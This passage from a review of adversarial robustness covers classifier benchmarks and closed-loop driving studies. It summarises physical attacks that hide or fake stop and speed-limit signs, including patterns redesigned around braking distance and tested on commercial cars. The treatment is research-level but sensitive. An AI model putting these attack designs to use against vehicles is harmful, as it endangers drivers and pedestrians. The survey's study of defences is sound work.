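A change of 8/255 is about 3 percent of a pixel's range. After ordinary training, every CIFAR-10 test picture that the network labels correctly has an error within that distance. After the best adversarial training, attacks find no error that close for nearly three quarters of the test pictures, so the training really does move the boundary a long way. This result also casts doubt on the ceiling of 67.49 percent that Zhang and Sun calculated for changes a quarter of that size. Either the attacks miss errors near many pictures or the ceiling is too low, and the second seems more likely.

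Progress on the RobustBench leaderboard has slowed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks a 2024 model first on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which studies how much accuracy models lose when made robust, found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024.

Measured robust accuracy also depends on how good the attacks are. The 2020 copy of the leaderboard contains four defences from 2019 and 2020, two of them from leading conferences, whose robust accuracy under AutoAttack was below 2 percent. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test robustness, reports that AutoAttack's inventors retested more than 50 defended models and got a lower score for all but one, often by more than ten points. Even AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. Bunzel, who uses AutoAttack scores, lists one CIFAR-10 model at 75.28 percent, which would put it in first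 place. RobustBench lists it second at 73.10 percent, probably because it records the lowest score from any attack.

A better attack can't lower certified accuracy if the proof and the software behind it are sound. Talluri notes that one test suite found bugs in three established verification tools. But the certificates cover much smaller changes. Changing every value in an ImageNet picture by 4/255 moves it a straight-line distance of about 6.1. LipNeXt's larger certificate covers a distance of 1 and holds for fewer than a quarter of the pictures. Certificates are also hard to obtain for transformers, the design behind today's language models, because the change in the output of their attention layers has no fixed limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

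### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report ordinary accuracy but not what the same network would have achieved without robust training. Bunzel collected the missing figures for the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. Where a figure for exactly the same design was available, the robust models' ordinary accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (with changes of 8/255 per pixel), 8.5 points on ImageNet and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

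Robust models lose less ordinary accuracy than they used to. On ImageNet, the average ordinary accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.56 percent in 2019 to 77.35 percent in 2024. But the loss is still large compared with the best ordinary models of any design. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model mislabels 0.5 percent of pictures, while the most robust one mislabels 6.3 percent. A developer who faces no attackers would therefore accept about twelve times as many errors by choosing the robust model.

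The leaderboard's figures give a rough idea of when the exchange is worthwhile. One network design mislabels 5.22 percent of ordinary pictures and every attacked one after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it mislabels 7.56 percent of ordinary pictures and 32.69 percent of attacked ones. If a share a of all pictures comes from an attacker, the two versions make equally many errors when

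5.22(1 − a) + 100a = 7.56(1 − a) + 32.69a,

which gives a of about 3.4 percent. Below roughly one attacked picture in thirty, the robust version makes more errors in total. It may still be the safer choice if the attacker picks the moments when an error would hurt someone.

Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can avoid some of the loss in ordinary accuracy that comes with robust training. One system that mixes the two networks' answers reaches 95.19 percent ordinary accuracy and 69.71 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Compared with the robust network alone, it makes about a quarter fewer errors on ordinary images, but its robust accuracy is four points lower.

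Certified training usually lowers ordinary accuracy more. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists three networks with interval-based training that certify about 35 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures for changes of 8/255 per pixel, but their ordinary accuracy is only 49 to 52 percent. LipNeXt does far better on ordinary pictures, but for smaller changes and with artificially generated training pictures. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) tuned each method for many different compromises and found that the best one depends on how much ordinary accuracy a developer is willing to lose. For example, in Hu and colleagues' comparison of networks trained without generated pictures, an older network certifies 49.0 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures for changes of 108/255, against 43.3 percent for a version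 of LipNeXt, but its ordinary accuracy is 71.6 percent against 85.0.

### Whether robustness carries over to other changes

Robustness to changes measured by one kind of distance partly carries over to changes measured by another. *Enhancing Certified Robustness* includes a network built to withstand changes that are small in straight-line distance. It labels 81.6 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and 68.8 percent when an attack may change every pixel value by up to 2/255. When the limit is 8/255, it labels 21.0 percent correctly. Much of that drop comes from the size of the change rather than how it is measured, because changing every pixel value by 8/255 amounts to a straight-line distance about twelve times the smallest one for which the network was certified.

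Adversarial training can make a network less accurate on foggy pictures. CIFAR-10-C consists of CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog, blur, noise and similar corruptions at five levels of severity. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 pictures with the heaviest fog. The network with ordinary training got 74.4 percent right, while the three adversarially trained networks got 38.8, 31.1 and 22.0 percent. Of those three, the one with the lowest robust accuracy did best. The usual explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog washes out.

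Adversarial training improves average accuracy across all the corruptions. The ordinary network averages 73.46 percent and one of the strongest adversarially trained networks averages 82.82 percent, although that network is also much larger and had extra training pictures. Methods aimed at corruptions do better. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each picture, reaches 89.09 percent, and the best entry reaches 92.78 percent. Both are also more accurate than the ordinary network on uncorrupted pictures. Adversarial training is therefore a poor choice for a developer who is worried about rain and blur but not attackers.

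Artificial fog changes only how a picture looks, while natural shifts in data, such as a new camera, another hospital or a different country, also change what is in it. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. It found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts, and that the main thing that helped was training on larger and more varied data. The models are now old, but the result is a good reason not to treat a RobustBench score as a forecast of performance in a new setting.

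### Why the average can rise while the worst case does not

MultiRobustBench tests CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, including elastic distortion, recolouring and changes to JPEG compression, each at 20 strengths. It ranks the models separately by average and worst-case performance. According to Talluri, the benchmark's creators found in 2023 that worst-case accuracy was below random guessing for the 16 models they tested, even where averages had improved. This partly reflects how strong the strongest attacks were, because a strong enough attack can make a classifier wrong nearly every time, while random guessing gets one CIFAR-10 picture in ten right under any attack. In a separate test of leading models, Talluri found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness.

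A model's average score can rise while its score in one condition falls. For example, a network might get 80 percent of pictures right in glare, 60 percent in blur and 40 percent in fog, for an average of 60 percent. If new training changes these scores to 95, 85 and 30, the average rises to 70 percent while the lowest score, for fog, falls by ten points. Results for fog on CIFAR-10-C follow this pattern.

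A stricter worst-case score counts a picture as correct only if the network labels it correctly under every kind of change. Suppose each of three changes fools the network on 20 pictures in 100. The average and lowest scores are both 80 percent. But if each change fools a different 20 pictures, the network labels only 40 correctly under all three, and an attacker who can choose the change for each picture will succeed on the other 60.

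For accidental changes, a safety engineer needs an average weighted by the operational profile, which is how often each condition occurs in use. The benchmark average instead gives every kind of corruption the same weight, as if heavy fog were as common on the road as slight blur. The worst-case figure describes a situation in which someone picks the most damaging change every time. With the weighted average, the best network for a ferry in a foggy harbour might differ from the best one for a warehouse robot.

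### Why distance alone does not give the chance of an error

Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that the distance to the nearest error is the wrong measure when nobody is looking for that error. They would instead describe the disturbances likely to affect a particular input x and calculate

chance of a flip at x = probability that f(x + n) ≠ f(x),

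where n is a random disturbance from that description. The program draws many disturbances and counts how often the answer changes.

One of their applications is predicting fog at an airport. Suppose a forecast depends on temperature and humidity, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees for the thermometer and 3 percentage points for the humidity sensor. On Monday, the forecast would flip if the temperature reading were 1 degree higher. That is a change of five standard deviations, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. On Tuesday, the forecast would flip if the humidity reading were 3 points higher. That is a change of one standard deviation, which has a probability of 16 percent. Tuesday's forecast is about half a million times as likely to flip, even though its margin is numerically three times as large.

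Measuring each reading in units of its own typical error would fix this example but not the general problem. An input with a boundary one standard deviation away on one side flips 16 percent of the time. An input with boundaries 1.2 standard deviations away on both sides has a larger margin but flips 23 percent of the time. The margin measures only the distance to the nearest piece of boundary, not how much boundary there is or in which directions it lies.

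If an input is farther from the decision boundary than any plausible disturbance could move it, no such disturbance can flip the prediction. Certificates of the sizes in the table are far too small to guarantee this for fog or a dirty lens, which can change many pixels by far more than 8/255.

Scher and Trügler say their approach suits only inputs made up of a few numbers, and it requires knowing what the real disturbances look like. Like a certificate, it can show that an answer is stable but not that it is right.

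### What a test set leaves out

In all of these experiments, the network labels pictures, but nothing acts on the labels. CIFAR-10 pictures come in no order, and the network's answer to one has no effect on the next. The tests therefore don't show whether an error would be corrected in a car's next frame or last until the car could no longer stop in time.

Every error on a benchmark also counts the same, and there is no guard, driver or brake that could prevent harm. The mix of pictures reflects how researchers assembled the collection, not what a deployed system would see. CIFAR-10, for example, has equal numbers of ships and frogs.

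Talluri searched nine influential works on testing robustness for research that might fill these gaps. Seven were computational experiments or benchmarks. None was a trial of deployed systems, a field study of real attacks or a study of how practitioners interpret robustness reports. Benchmarks measure only one of the links between a changed input and harm, the chance of a wrong output, and only for certain artificial changes.

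## What happens to model errors in simulated driving

In the usual design of a self-driving car, a detector finds objects in each camera frame, and a tracker keeps a record of those objects from one frame to the next. A planner uses this record, rather than a single frame, to choose a path and a speed, and a controller works the brakes and steering. A closed-loop simulation runs all four parts together, so braking late, for example, changes the next frame the detector receives. It can therefore show how often a detector error leads to an error in the tracker's record and then to a wrong action by the car.

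### Stop signs that the detector missed

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector also make a car drive past the sign. The attacks are printed patterns on the face of the sign. The team used three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, against four detectors. Three were versions of YOLO, a design fast enough for real-time use, and the fourth was Faster R-CNN, which is slower but usually more accurate.

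The attacks' inventors did not supply their code, so the team rebuilt RP2 and FTE and printed SIB from pictures its inventors shared. The rebuilt RP2 hid the sign in 61.0 percent of frames at distances up to 30 feet, close to the 63.5 percent in the original paper.

Wang and colleagues set up the full-size printed signs beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres away down to 4 metres. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands, using at least 400 frames per measurement. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed, from different starting points. The simulator supplied a correct detection in every frame, and the program deleted detections at random so that the detection rate matched the one measured for the car's current distance. The rest of the car's software was a standard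 tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and a speed controller of the kind used in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system.

| Detector and attack | Clean sign missed | Altered sign missed | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, RP2 | 66.4% | 71.2% | 0% |
| YOLO v3, SIB | 44.5% | 53.1% | 0% |
| YOLO v3, FTE | 44.5% | 53.3% | 0% |
| YOLO v5, FTE | 26.0% | 41.0% | 0% |
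| Faster R-CNN, SIB | 0.0% | 5.2% | 0% |

The car never crossed the stop line, even though the detector missed the attacked sign up to 71.2 percent of the time. The attack accounts for little of that figure, which Wang and colleagues averaged over the nine distance bands. In five of those bands, YOLO v2 never detected even a clean sign. Averaging their miss rates for clean signs in the same way gives 66.4 percent, so the attack added only about five points. The largest increase for any detector was 15 points, for YOLO v5.

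The zeros in the table are also limited evidence, because each row covers only 30 runs with the altered sign. A car with a 5 percent chance of running the sign each time, which would be unacceptable on a real road, would still have about a one in five chance of completing all 30 runs without a violation.

### How a tracker absorbs misses

A tracker opens a record for an object after several consecutive detections and deletes it after several consecutive misses. Apollo's tracker needs four detections to open a record and six misses to delete it. Autoware, another driving system, uses three and five, and one research tracker uses four and 40. Once the tracker has a record of the sign, isolated misses therefore don't delete it.

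The car can stop before the line only if the record exists when it reaches its braking distance, which is about 15 metres at 30 mph. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v3 still found the SIB sign in 90.4 percent of frames. At that rate, if misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in any given six frames in a row is less than one in a million. The attack worked best beyond 25 metres, where the detector never found the altered sign, but at 30 mph the car did not yet need to brake at that distance.

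The result depends on how hard the car can brake. Wang and colleagues repeated the YOLO v5 test at 35 mph with the three tracker settings above and two braking rates. When the car could slow by 6 metres per second every second, the original attack again caused no violations. At 3.4, the rate they call safe deceleration, it caused violations in 20 to 50 percent of runs, depending on the tracker. Stopping from 35 mph takes about 20 metres at the harder rate and 36 metres at the gentler one. YOLO v5 never detected the altered sign from more than 35 metres away. A wet road would also lengthen the stopping distance.

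The result also did not carry over to pedestrians. In the same simulator, the car hit a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with a published pattern in about 47 percent of runs on average, and in every run with YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph. The shirt hid its wearer from YOLO v2 in 86 percent of frames at 15 to 20 metres and 96 percent at 20 to 25 metres, the distances at which the car needed to detect the pedestrian. Wang and colleagues' collision table has no results for an ordinary shirt, so some of the collisions might have happened anyway.

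An earlier stop-sign test by some of the same researchers also found that the tracker compensated for most missed detections. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of research on attacks against driving systems, simulated three attacks under 45 combinations of speed, weather and light. Two of the attacks never made the car run the sign. The third succeeded only at 10 mph, the lowest speed tested. It hid the sign in over 90 percent of frames within 10 metres, and a slow car captures more frames at that range, enough for the tracker to delete the sign.

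### An attack planned around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to take account of the whole car. Earlier designers had optimised their patterns for signs of all sizes in the picture equally. The size of a sign in the picture is

s = Lf/D,

where L is its real size, f the camera's focal length and D its distance. If the car travels at speed v and its camera takes η frames a second, the number of frames per unit of size is

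ηLf/(vs²).

Most frames therefore show a small, distant sign, and the team gave small sizes more weight when redesigning the patterns. It also limited the sizes to those seen from the greatest distance at which the detector can find a clean sign down to the braking distance. Once the car is closer than the braking distance, it cannot stop in time even if the detector finds the sign.

| Detector and attack | Missed at all distances, before → after | Missed in the critical range, before → after | Violations after redesign at 25, 30 and 35 mph |
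|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, RP2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 100%, –, – |
| YOLO v3, FTE | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 40%, 100%, – |
| YOLO v5, FTE | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 10%, 80%, 100% |

The dashes mark speeds excluded from the comparison because the car did not always stop for a clean sign. The 10 percent for YOLO v5 at 25 mph required a further adjustment to the pattern. On average across the table, violations rose from zero to about 70 percent. Changing only the weights on sizes raised them by about 20 points, and changing only the range raised them by about 28, so the two changes had more effect together than separately.

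For YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the average miss rate rose by about half, but violations, which had occurred in none of the runs, now occurred in all of them. The rest of the car had prevented violations when attackers ignored the braking distance, but not when an attacker took it into account. The attacker in these tests knew the detector's inner workings, and Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the attack would work on a real car. Still, a manufacturer can't treat the tracker as a defence just because it stopped the attacks published so far.

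The same reasoning applies to robust training. A method that halved the misses at 40 metres would improve the detector's average score but would not make the car more likely to stop. A smaller improvement at 20 to 35 metres might prevent most of the violations at 35 mph.

### Why misses in a row are more dangerous

In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, the program decided separately for each frame whether to delete the detection. This makes long runs of misses rare. Suppose a tracker deletes a sign after ten misses in a row, and the detector misses 60 percent of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that ten given frames are all misses is

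0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 percent.

A car has more than one chance to lose the sign. At 35 mph, with 20 frames a second, it passes through about 19 frames between 35 and 20 metres. The chance of at least ten misses in a row somewhere among them rises steeply with the miss rate:

| Frames missed | Chance of ten misses in a row within 19 frames |
|---|---|
| 60% | 3% |
| 80% | 30% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 98% | 96% |

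Reducing the miss rate from 80 to 60 percent would cut the chance of losing the sign by a factor of about ten. Reducing it further could lower that chance by at most three more percentage points. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack could fool the detector in up to 98 percent of frames and still not affect tracking. That is plausible for a tracker with a long memory. If the tracker deletes a sign only after 40 misses in a row, the chance that 40 given frames are all misses is about 45 percent at a miss rate of 98 percent. But a tracker that waits so long also keeps false objects for longer.

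Real misses are rarely independent, because consecutive frames show almost the same picture. A sticker on the sign appears in every frame, and low sun or a dirty lens may affect the camera for several seconds. In the extreme case, the detector would miss the sign in every frame on 60 percent of approaches and in no frame on the rest. The average miss rate would still be 60 percent, but the tracker would fail to record the sign on 60 percent of approaches instead of 3 percent.

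The simulation varied the miss rate with distance, which preserved one source of streaks, but it scattered the misses at random within each distance band. If the filmed misses came in streaks within a band, the simulation made the original attacks look less dangerous than they were. Replaying the filmed sequence of hits and misses would have avoided this problem. Without that replay, the absence of violations is good evidence that a tracker corrects scattered misses, but weaker evidence that it would have corrected the real ones.

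Robust training could therefore raise a detector's accuracy considerably by removing scattered misses that the tracker already corrects. It would improve safety more by shortening the streaks. Robust accuracy doesn't show which of these changes occurred, but Salay and colleagues' definition of dangerous errors as patterns over time separates them.

### How seldom researchers test the whole car

Shen and colleagues examined 53 papers on attacks against driving systems, nearly all from 2017 to 2021, and found that 74.6 percent of the work tested only the attacked component. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, only 7.4 percent of the work included a test of the whole system. By contrast, all of the attack papers on drones and 94 percent of those on speech recognition tested the whole system. Part of the reason is that a suitable test vehicle costs about 250,000 dollars,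 by Shen and colleagues' estimate, and even a simulator takes considerable work to adapt.

Such tests were still rare a few years later. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues began with 9,748 search results, kept 1,125 after filtering by place of publication, and ended with 21 studies of attacks that cause the whole system to fail. Their criteria were strict, so 21 is not a complete count. But most published success rates for attacks on driving models measure wrong outputs, not crashes.

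### When detection scores and safety come apart

The stop-sign tests show that a car can drive safely despite many missed detections. In the doctoral thesis *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang (2022) found the same for false detections, but also found that a small loss of precision can cause a large loss of safety. Zhang ran two detectors, DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, on 600 recorded street scenes and passed their output to a planner, which looked for a path to a point 15 metres away in the same lane or a neighbouring one. A scene counted as safe if the planner found a path that hit nothing. This test connects detection errors to driving decisions, but it isn't a closed loop, because the recorded scene doesn't respond to the car.

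One attack changed every pixel by an amount too small for people to notice. It reduced DSGN's average precision from 53 percent to almost zero. Average precision is a standard score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The share of safe scenes for a car keeping its lane stayed at 95.8 percent. Zhang explains that the attack mostly made DSGN report false objects at the roadside, which lower the precision score but are not in the car's way.

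A small printed patch had the opposite effect on Stereo R-CNN, because one falsely detected object in the lane did more harm than many beside the road. When Zhang placed the patch in the part of the image the car was heading towards, average precision fell only from 38.2 to 35.2 percent, but the share of safe scenes for a car keeping its lane fell from 95.3 to 54.7 percent.

Under the attack that left DSGN with almost no precision, collisions rose from 1.7 to 3.6 percent of planned lane changes to the right. A doubling of collisions would be serious on the road, though Zhang describes it as barely a change. In the patch test, most of the lost safety came from scenes in which the planner found no path. Collisions rose from about 1.1 to 2.7 percent of all scenes. A car with no path can often stop, which may be dangerous in fast traffic but is usually better than a crash.

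### Crashes from errors that look harmless

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for errors that would score well on detection tests and still cause a crash. They altered the list of detected vehicles in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, rather than the camera images. Before the search, they adjusted the system until 100 random samples of a real detector's typical errors caused no collisions in any of five traffic situations.

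The search first removed each nearby vehicle from the list for a whole drive to find which removals caused a crash. It then looked for the shortest gap in detection that would still cause one. Finally, it restored as many detections as possible and added small errors in position and orientation, keeping only changes that improved the detection score and still ended in a crash.

Most of the resulting error sequences scored better than 99 percent of the real detector's results on recorded drives. In a left turn across traffic, a crash required only one missed detection among 390, together with position errors averaging 6 centimetres. In a right turn, a crash required six misses among 813. Crashes were harder to cause when the car was following another in the same lane, and every one the search found there involved at least 63 misses.

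These crashes happened even though the system had a tracker that kept unseen vehicles on record for a second. A tracker can fill short gaps in detection, but it can't easily correct a series of detections that are all slightly off in the same direction. Sadeghi and colleagues noticed that some of the attacks worked this way, shifting a vehicle's apparent position a little at a time.

When the team randomly changed the error sequences, the share that still caused a crash dropped quickly, while the detection scores stayed high. Such failures therefore occupy small, isolated regions among the possible errors, much as adversarial examples do among images. Each sequence that causes a crash may be very unlikely, but nobody knows how many there are, and Sadeghi and colleagues say that their total probability can't be computed in practice. A hundred trouble-free samples in each situation rule out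 a common failure but not one that occurs once in a thousand drives.

A robustly trained detector might make fewer of these errors, but the experiment gives at least as much reason to improve the planner. A planner that left more room before turning across traffic would tolerate a position error of 6 centimetres, whatever caused it.

### What happens without a separate check

Some driving systems have a safeguard that does not depend on the attacked model. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested attacks on complete driving programs submitted to a public CARLA competition. In one case, the attack made the model predict a left turn, which is a success by the usual measure, but the program's GPS-based rules corrected the mistake and the route was unaffected.

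Newer designs leave less room for such corrections, because a single network goes from camera images to a planned path. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacked four planners that generate candidate paths and score them with another part of the network. Changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, the limit used in the main CIFAR-10 benchmark, led to collision rates of 25.8 to 50.7 percent. The planner with the lowest rate combines several separate safety predictions in its scoring. An older attack with the same pixel limit lowered driving scores by 16 to 34 percent, compared with 40 to 80 percent for the new attack, because it disrupted the generation of paths but ignored the scoring. As with the stop signs, attacks did more damage when they targeted the step that decides what the car does.

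Robust training might help these planners most, since fewer later steps can correct an error. But the attacker in this test altered the digital images directly, which on a real car would require access to the camera's data.

### Robust and ordinary models in the same simulated car

Very few experiments have put an ordinary model and a robustly trained one in the same simulated car and counted collisions, with and without disturbances. This would be the most direct way to measure how robust training affects safety. Wang and colleagues leave the effect of defences on the whole car to future work.

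Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, come closest to answering this question. They trained UniAD and VAD, two networks that turn camera images into a planned path through a series of connected modules. Their version of adversarial training alters the images, adds worst-case noise to the information passed between modules, and adjusts how much each module's errors count. They then tested both networks in the CARLA driving simulator, adding noise prepared in advance to every camera image.

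| Network and condition | Driving score | Merging | Overtaking | Emergency braking | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, ordinary, no attack | 39.42 | 4.11% | 12.50% | 14.54% | 18.54% |
| UniAD, ordinary, attacked | 37.91 | 1.25% | 6.67% | 7.27% | 17.64% |
| UniAD, robust, attacked | 38.86 | 3.33% | 10.32% | 27.41% | 27.41% |
| VAD, ordinary, no attack | 37.72 | 12.50% | 17.50% | 14.54% | 25.55% |
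| VAD, ordinary, attacked | 25.64 | 5.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 20.00% |
| VAD, robust, attacked | 35.39 | 12.5% | 16.7% | 11.8% | 22.68% |

The percentages are success rates on each task. Robust training helped both networks under attack, and VAD recovered most of what it had lost. In one illustrated scene, the ordinary network, under attack, drove into a bicycle, while the robust one steered around it.

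The size of the benefit is uncertain. For the robust VAD network, the paper's table gives a driving score of 35.39, but its text gives 26.87, which would be hardly better than no robust training. The robust UniAD network braked successfully almost twice as often under attack as the ordinary one did without an attack. This is surprising, and the figure may be a copying error because it is identical to the one for traffic signs. The ordinary networks also drove poorly even without an attack, failing about 85 percent of emergency-braking tasks.

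Zhang and colleagues report no collision rates, and no simulated drives in which the robust networks weren't under attack. Their tests on recorded drives suggest that the lack of such drives matters. With no attack, robust training increased the average error of UniAD's planned path over the next three seconds from 1.08 to 1.28 metres, and VAD's from 0.73 to 1.08 metres. Under the strongest standard attack, it reduced UniAD's error from 2.55 to 1.78 metres, but VAD's only from 1.35 to 1.24 metres. For VAD, robust training added about three times as much error without an attack as it removed under one. Only driving the robust network in undisturbed traffic would show whether the extra 35 centimetres cause collisions.

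Robust training had some benefit without an attacker. On recorded drives with artificial snow, frost, spatter, noise and altered contrast, it reduced the error of the planned path by 0.15 metres on average. Those results are more encouraging than the ones for fog on CIFAR-10-C, but they don't show how often the car would have hit something.

Collision figures exist for a different kind of robust training, which changes the traffic instead of the pixels. *CAT* (2023) trained a simulated driver against other vehicles whose paths a program kept adjusting to cause a crash. This reduced the crash rate by 6.46 percent in ordinary recorded scenes and 15.18 percent in dangerous ones, compared with training on recorded traffic.

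*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports larger gains for two recent planners. Its method generates dangerous scenes that target each planner's weaknesses. After training on them, SparseDrive's closed-loop collision rate fell from 28.0 to 12.2 percent, and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5 to 19.2 percent. SparseDrive's collision rate on ordinary recorded drives did not change. These results show that training can prevent simulated collisions when it targets the situations in which the car crashes, but they are not evidence for wider margins around individual pictures.

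The same experiment also shows that testing such training without a closed loop can be misleading. Training on dangerous scenes that were not aimed at a particular planner gave DiffusionDrive its best results on a test that replayed recorded traffic and ignored the planner's actions. But when the planner drove, its collision rate was 38.8 percent, slightly higher than before the training.

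## What tests of real vehicles and accident records show

Simulating a car requires assumptions about how long its tracker retains a sign and how hard it can brake. Manufacturers rarely publish these details for cars on sale, so outsiders have to drive a car past an altered sign to see what happens. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) did this with four cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, the first large measurement of its kind. Earlier attack papers had each tested at most one commercial model. The team included some of the researchers who ran the simulated stop-sign tests.

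### Attacks on the sign recognition of four cars

All four cars were recent models from brands among the fifteen best-selling in the United States. Each read road signs with a camera and displayed them to the driver. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack. Wang and colleagues agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which car was which, so they call them C1 to C4.

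The team rebuilt RP2, SIB and FTE, the three attacks from the simulated tests. The cars' own models are secret, so the team designed each pattern against one of two public detectors, YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN, and tested whether it also worked on the cars. The team ran each of the 30 combinations of attack, detector and the five functions three times. They drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or as the car passed a speed limit sign. Every car displayed the unaltered signs every time.

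| Car | Function | Attacks that hid the sign | Remembers a sign it can no longer see |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit sign | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit sign | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit sign | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two combinations of attack and car worked in all three runs and the other 28 never worked, an overall success rate of 6.67 percent. The attacks had averaged 51.6 percent when their inventors tested them on detectors other than the ones they were designed to fool. Those earlier scores also did not predict which attacks would work on the cars. One version of RP2, the attack with the lowest score (18.9 percent), fooled C2 every time, while FTE, which had the highest (89.8 percent), fooled none of the cars.

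With only three runs, an attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing every time, so some of the 28 failures may involve attacks that sometimes work. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2 percent of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four. The test also checked only what the dashboard displayed. A driver who sees the stop sign will usually stop whatever the display shows, so even C2's failures would not necessarily have led to a wrong action.

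### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep signs in memory much longer than the trackers in the simulations do. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had stood. C2, C3 and C4 responded to the missing sign in every run. The team calls this spatial memorization, meaning that the car keeps a detected sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position, however long that takes. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds of last detecting it.

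With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed all the way along the approach, because one good look is enough for the car to store it. An attacker who wants to fake a sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose the approach consists of m stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack succeeds in each stretch with probability x. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ,

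chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

The full metric lets x vary with distance. Attack papers usually report the average success per frame, which in this simple case is x. The table shows how much the whole system's results differ from x when there are five stretches.

| Success in each stretch | Real sign hidden | False sign stored |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
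| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 5% | under 0.01% | 23% |

When the usual score is 50 percent, it is 46.9 percentage points too high for hiding attacks and 46.9 points too low for faking attacks. The same correction changed the ranking of real attacks. Against the detector SIB was designed for, its hiding version succeeded in about three times as many frames as its faking version, but under the new metric the hiding version scored 45.1 percent and the faking version 87.6 percent. The score for RP2's hiding attack fell from 56.8 to 6.6 percent.

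The direction of this correction is more certain than its size, because the calculation assumes independence, like the earlier one for misses in a row. If a pattern instead worked for the whole approach or not at all, an attack with a 50 percent score would hide or fake a sign half the time.

The formula also suggests that the attacks were unusually unlikely to succeed in the parking structure test because the car was moving slowly. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, and less than four at 30 mph. If an attack had a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign in any given second, it would hide the sign for the whole approach 9 percent of the time at 5 mph and 67 percent of the time at 30 mph. But low speed helped the attacker in the simulations by Shen and colleagues, so the effect of speed depends on how the car stores past detections.

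Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed on real cars. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the memory exists. All six attacks failed on C1, which has no such memory, while two succeeded on C2, which has one. The cars' detectors must differ in other ways too, and one car without the memory is not enough for a comparison.

If robust training reduced an attack's success in each stretch from 50 to 20 percent, hiding a sign would go from difficult to nearly impossible, but faking one would still work two times in three. To keep the success rate for faked signs below 10 percent, training would have to reduce the success in each stretch to about 2 percent. The alternative is to change the memory, for example by requiring several separate detections before the car stores a sign, but the car would then miss more real signs.

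Tests of faked signs on cars fit this account. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that resemble street art or logos but that detectors identify as signs. Only 21 percent of the people they surveyed took the posters for real signs. On two production cars, the posters made the display show a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing in 97 percent of runs, with ten runs in each scenario. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 6.67 percent for hidden signs, because the attack was newer and the cars may have been different.

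Again, success meant that a symbol appeared on a display. Ma and colleagues used a simulator to test whether a car would act on a false stop sign. Theirs made the car stop in all ten runs. SIB's never did, because the detector recognised it only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision. Faking a sign is therefore easier than hiding one only if the detector recognises the fake early enough. Faking a sign can also cause a different kind of harm, because a car that brakes suddenly for a false sign is most likely to be hit from behind.

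### Attacks at other points in the system

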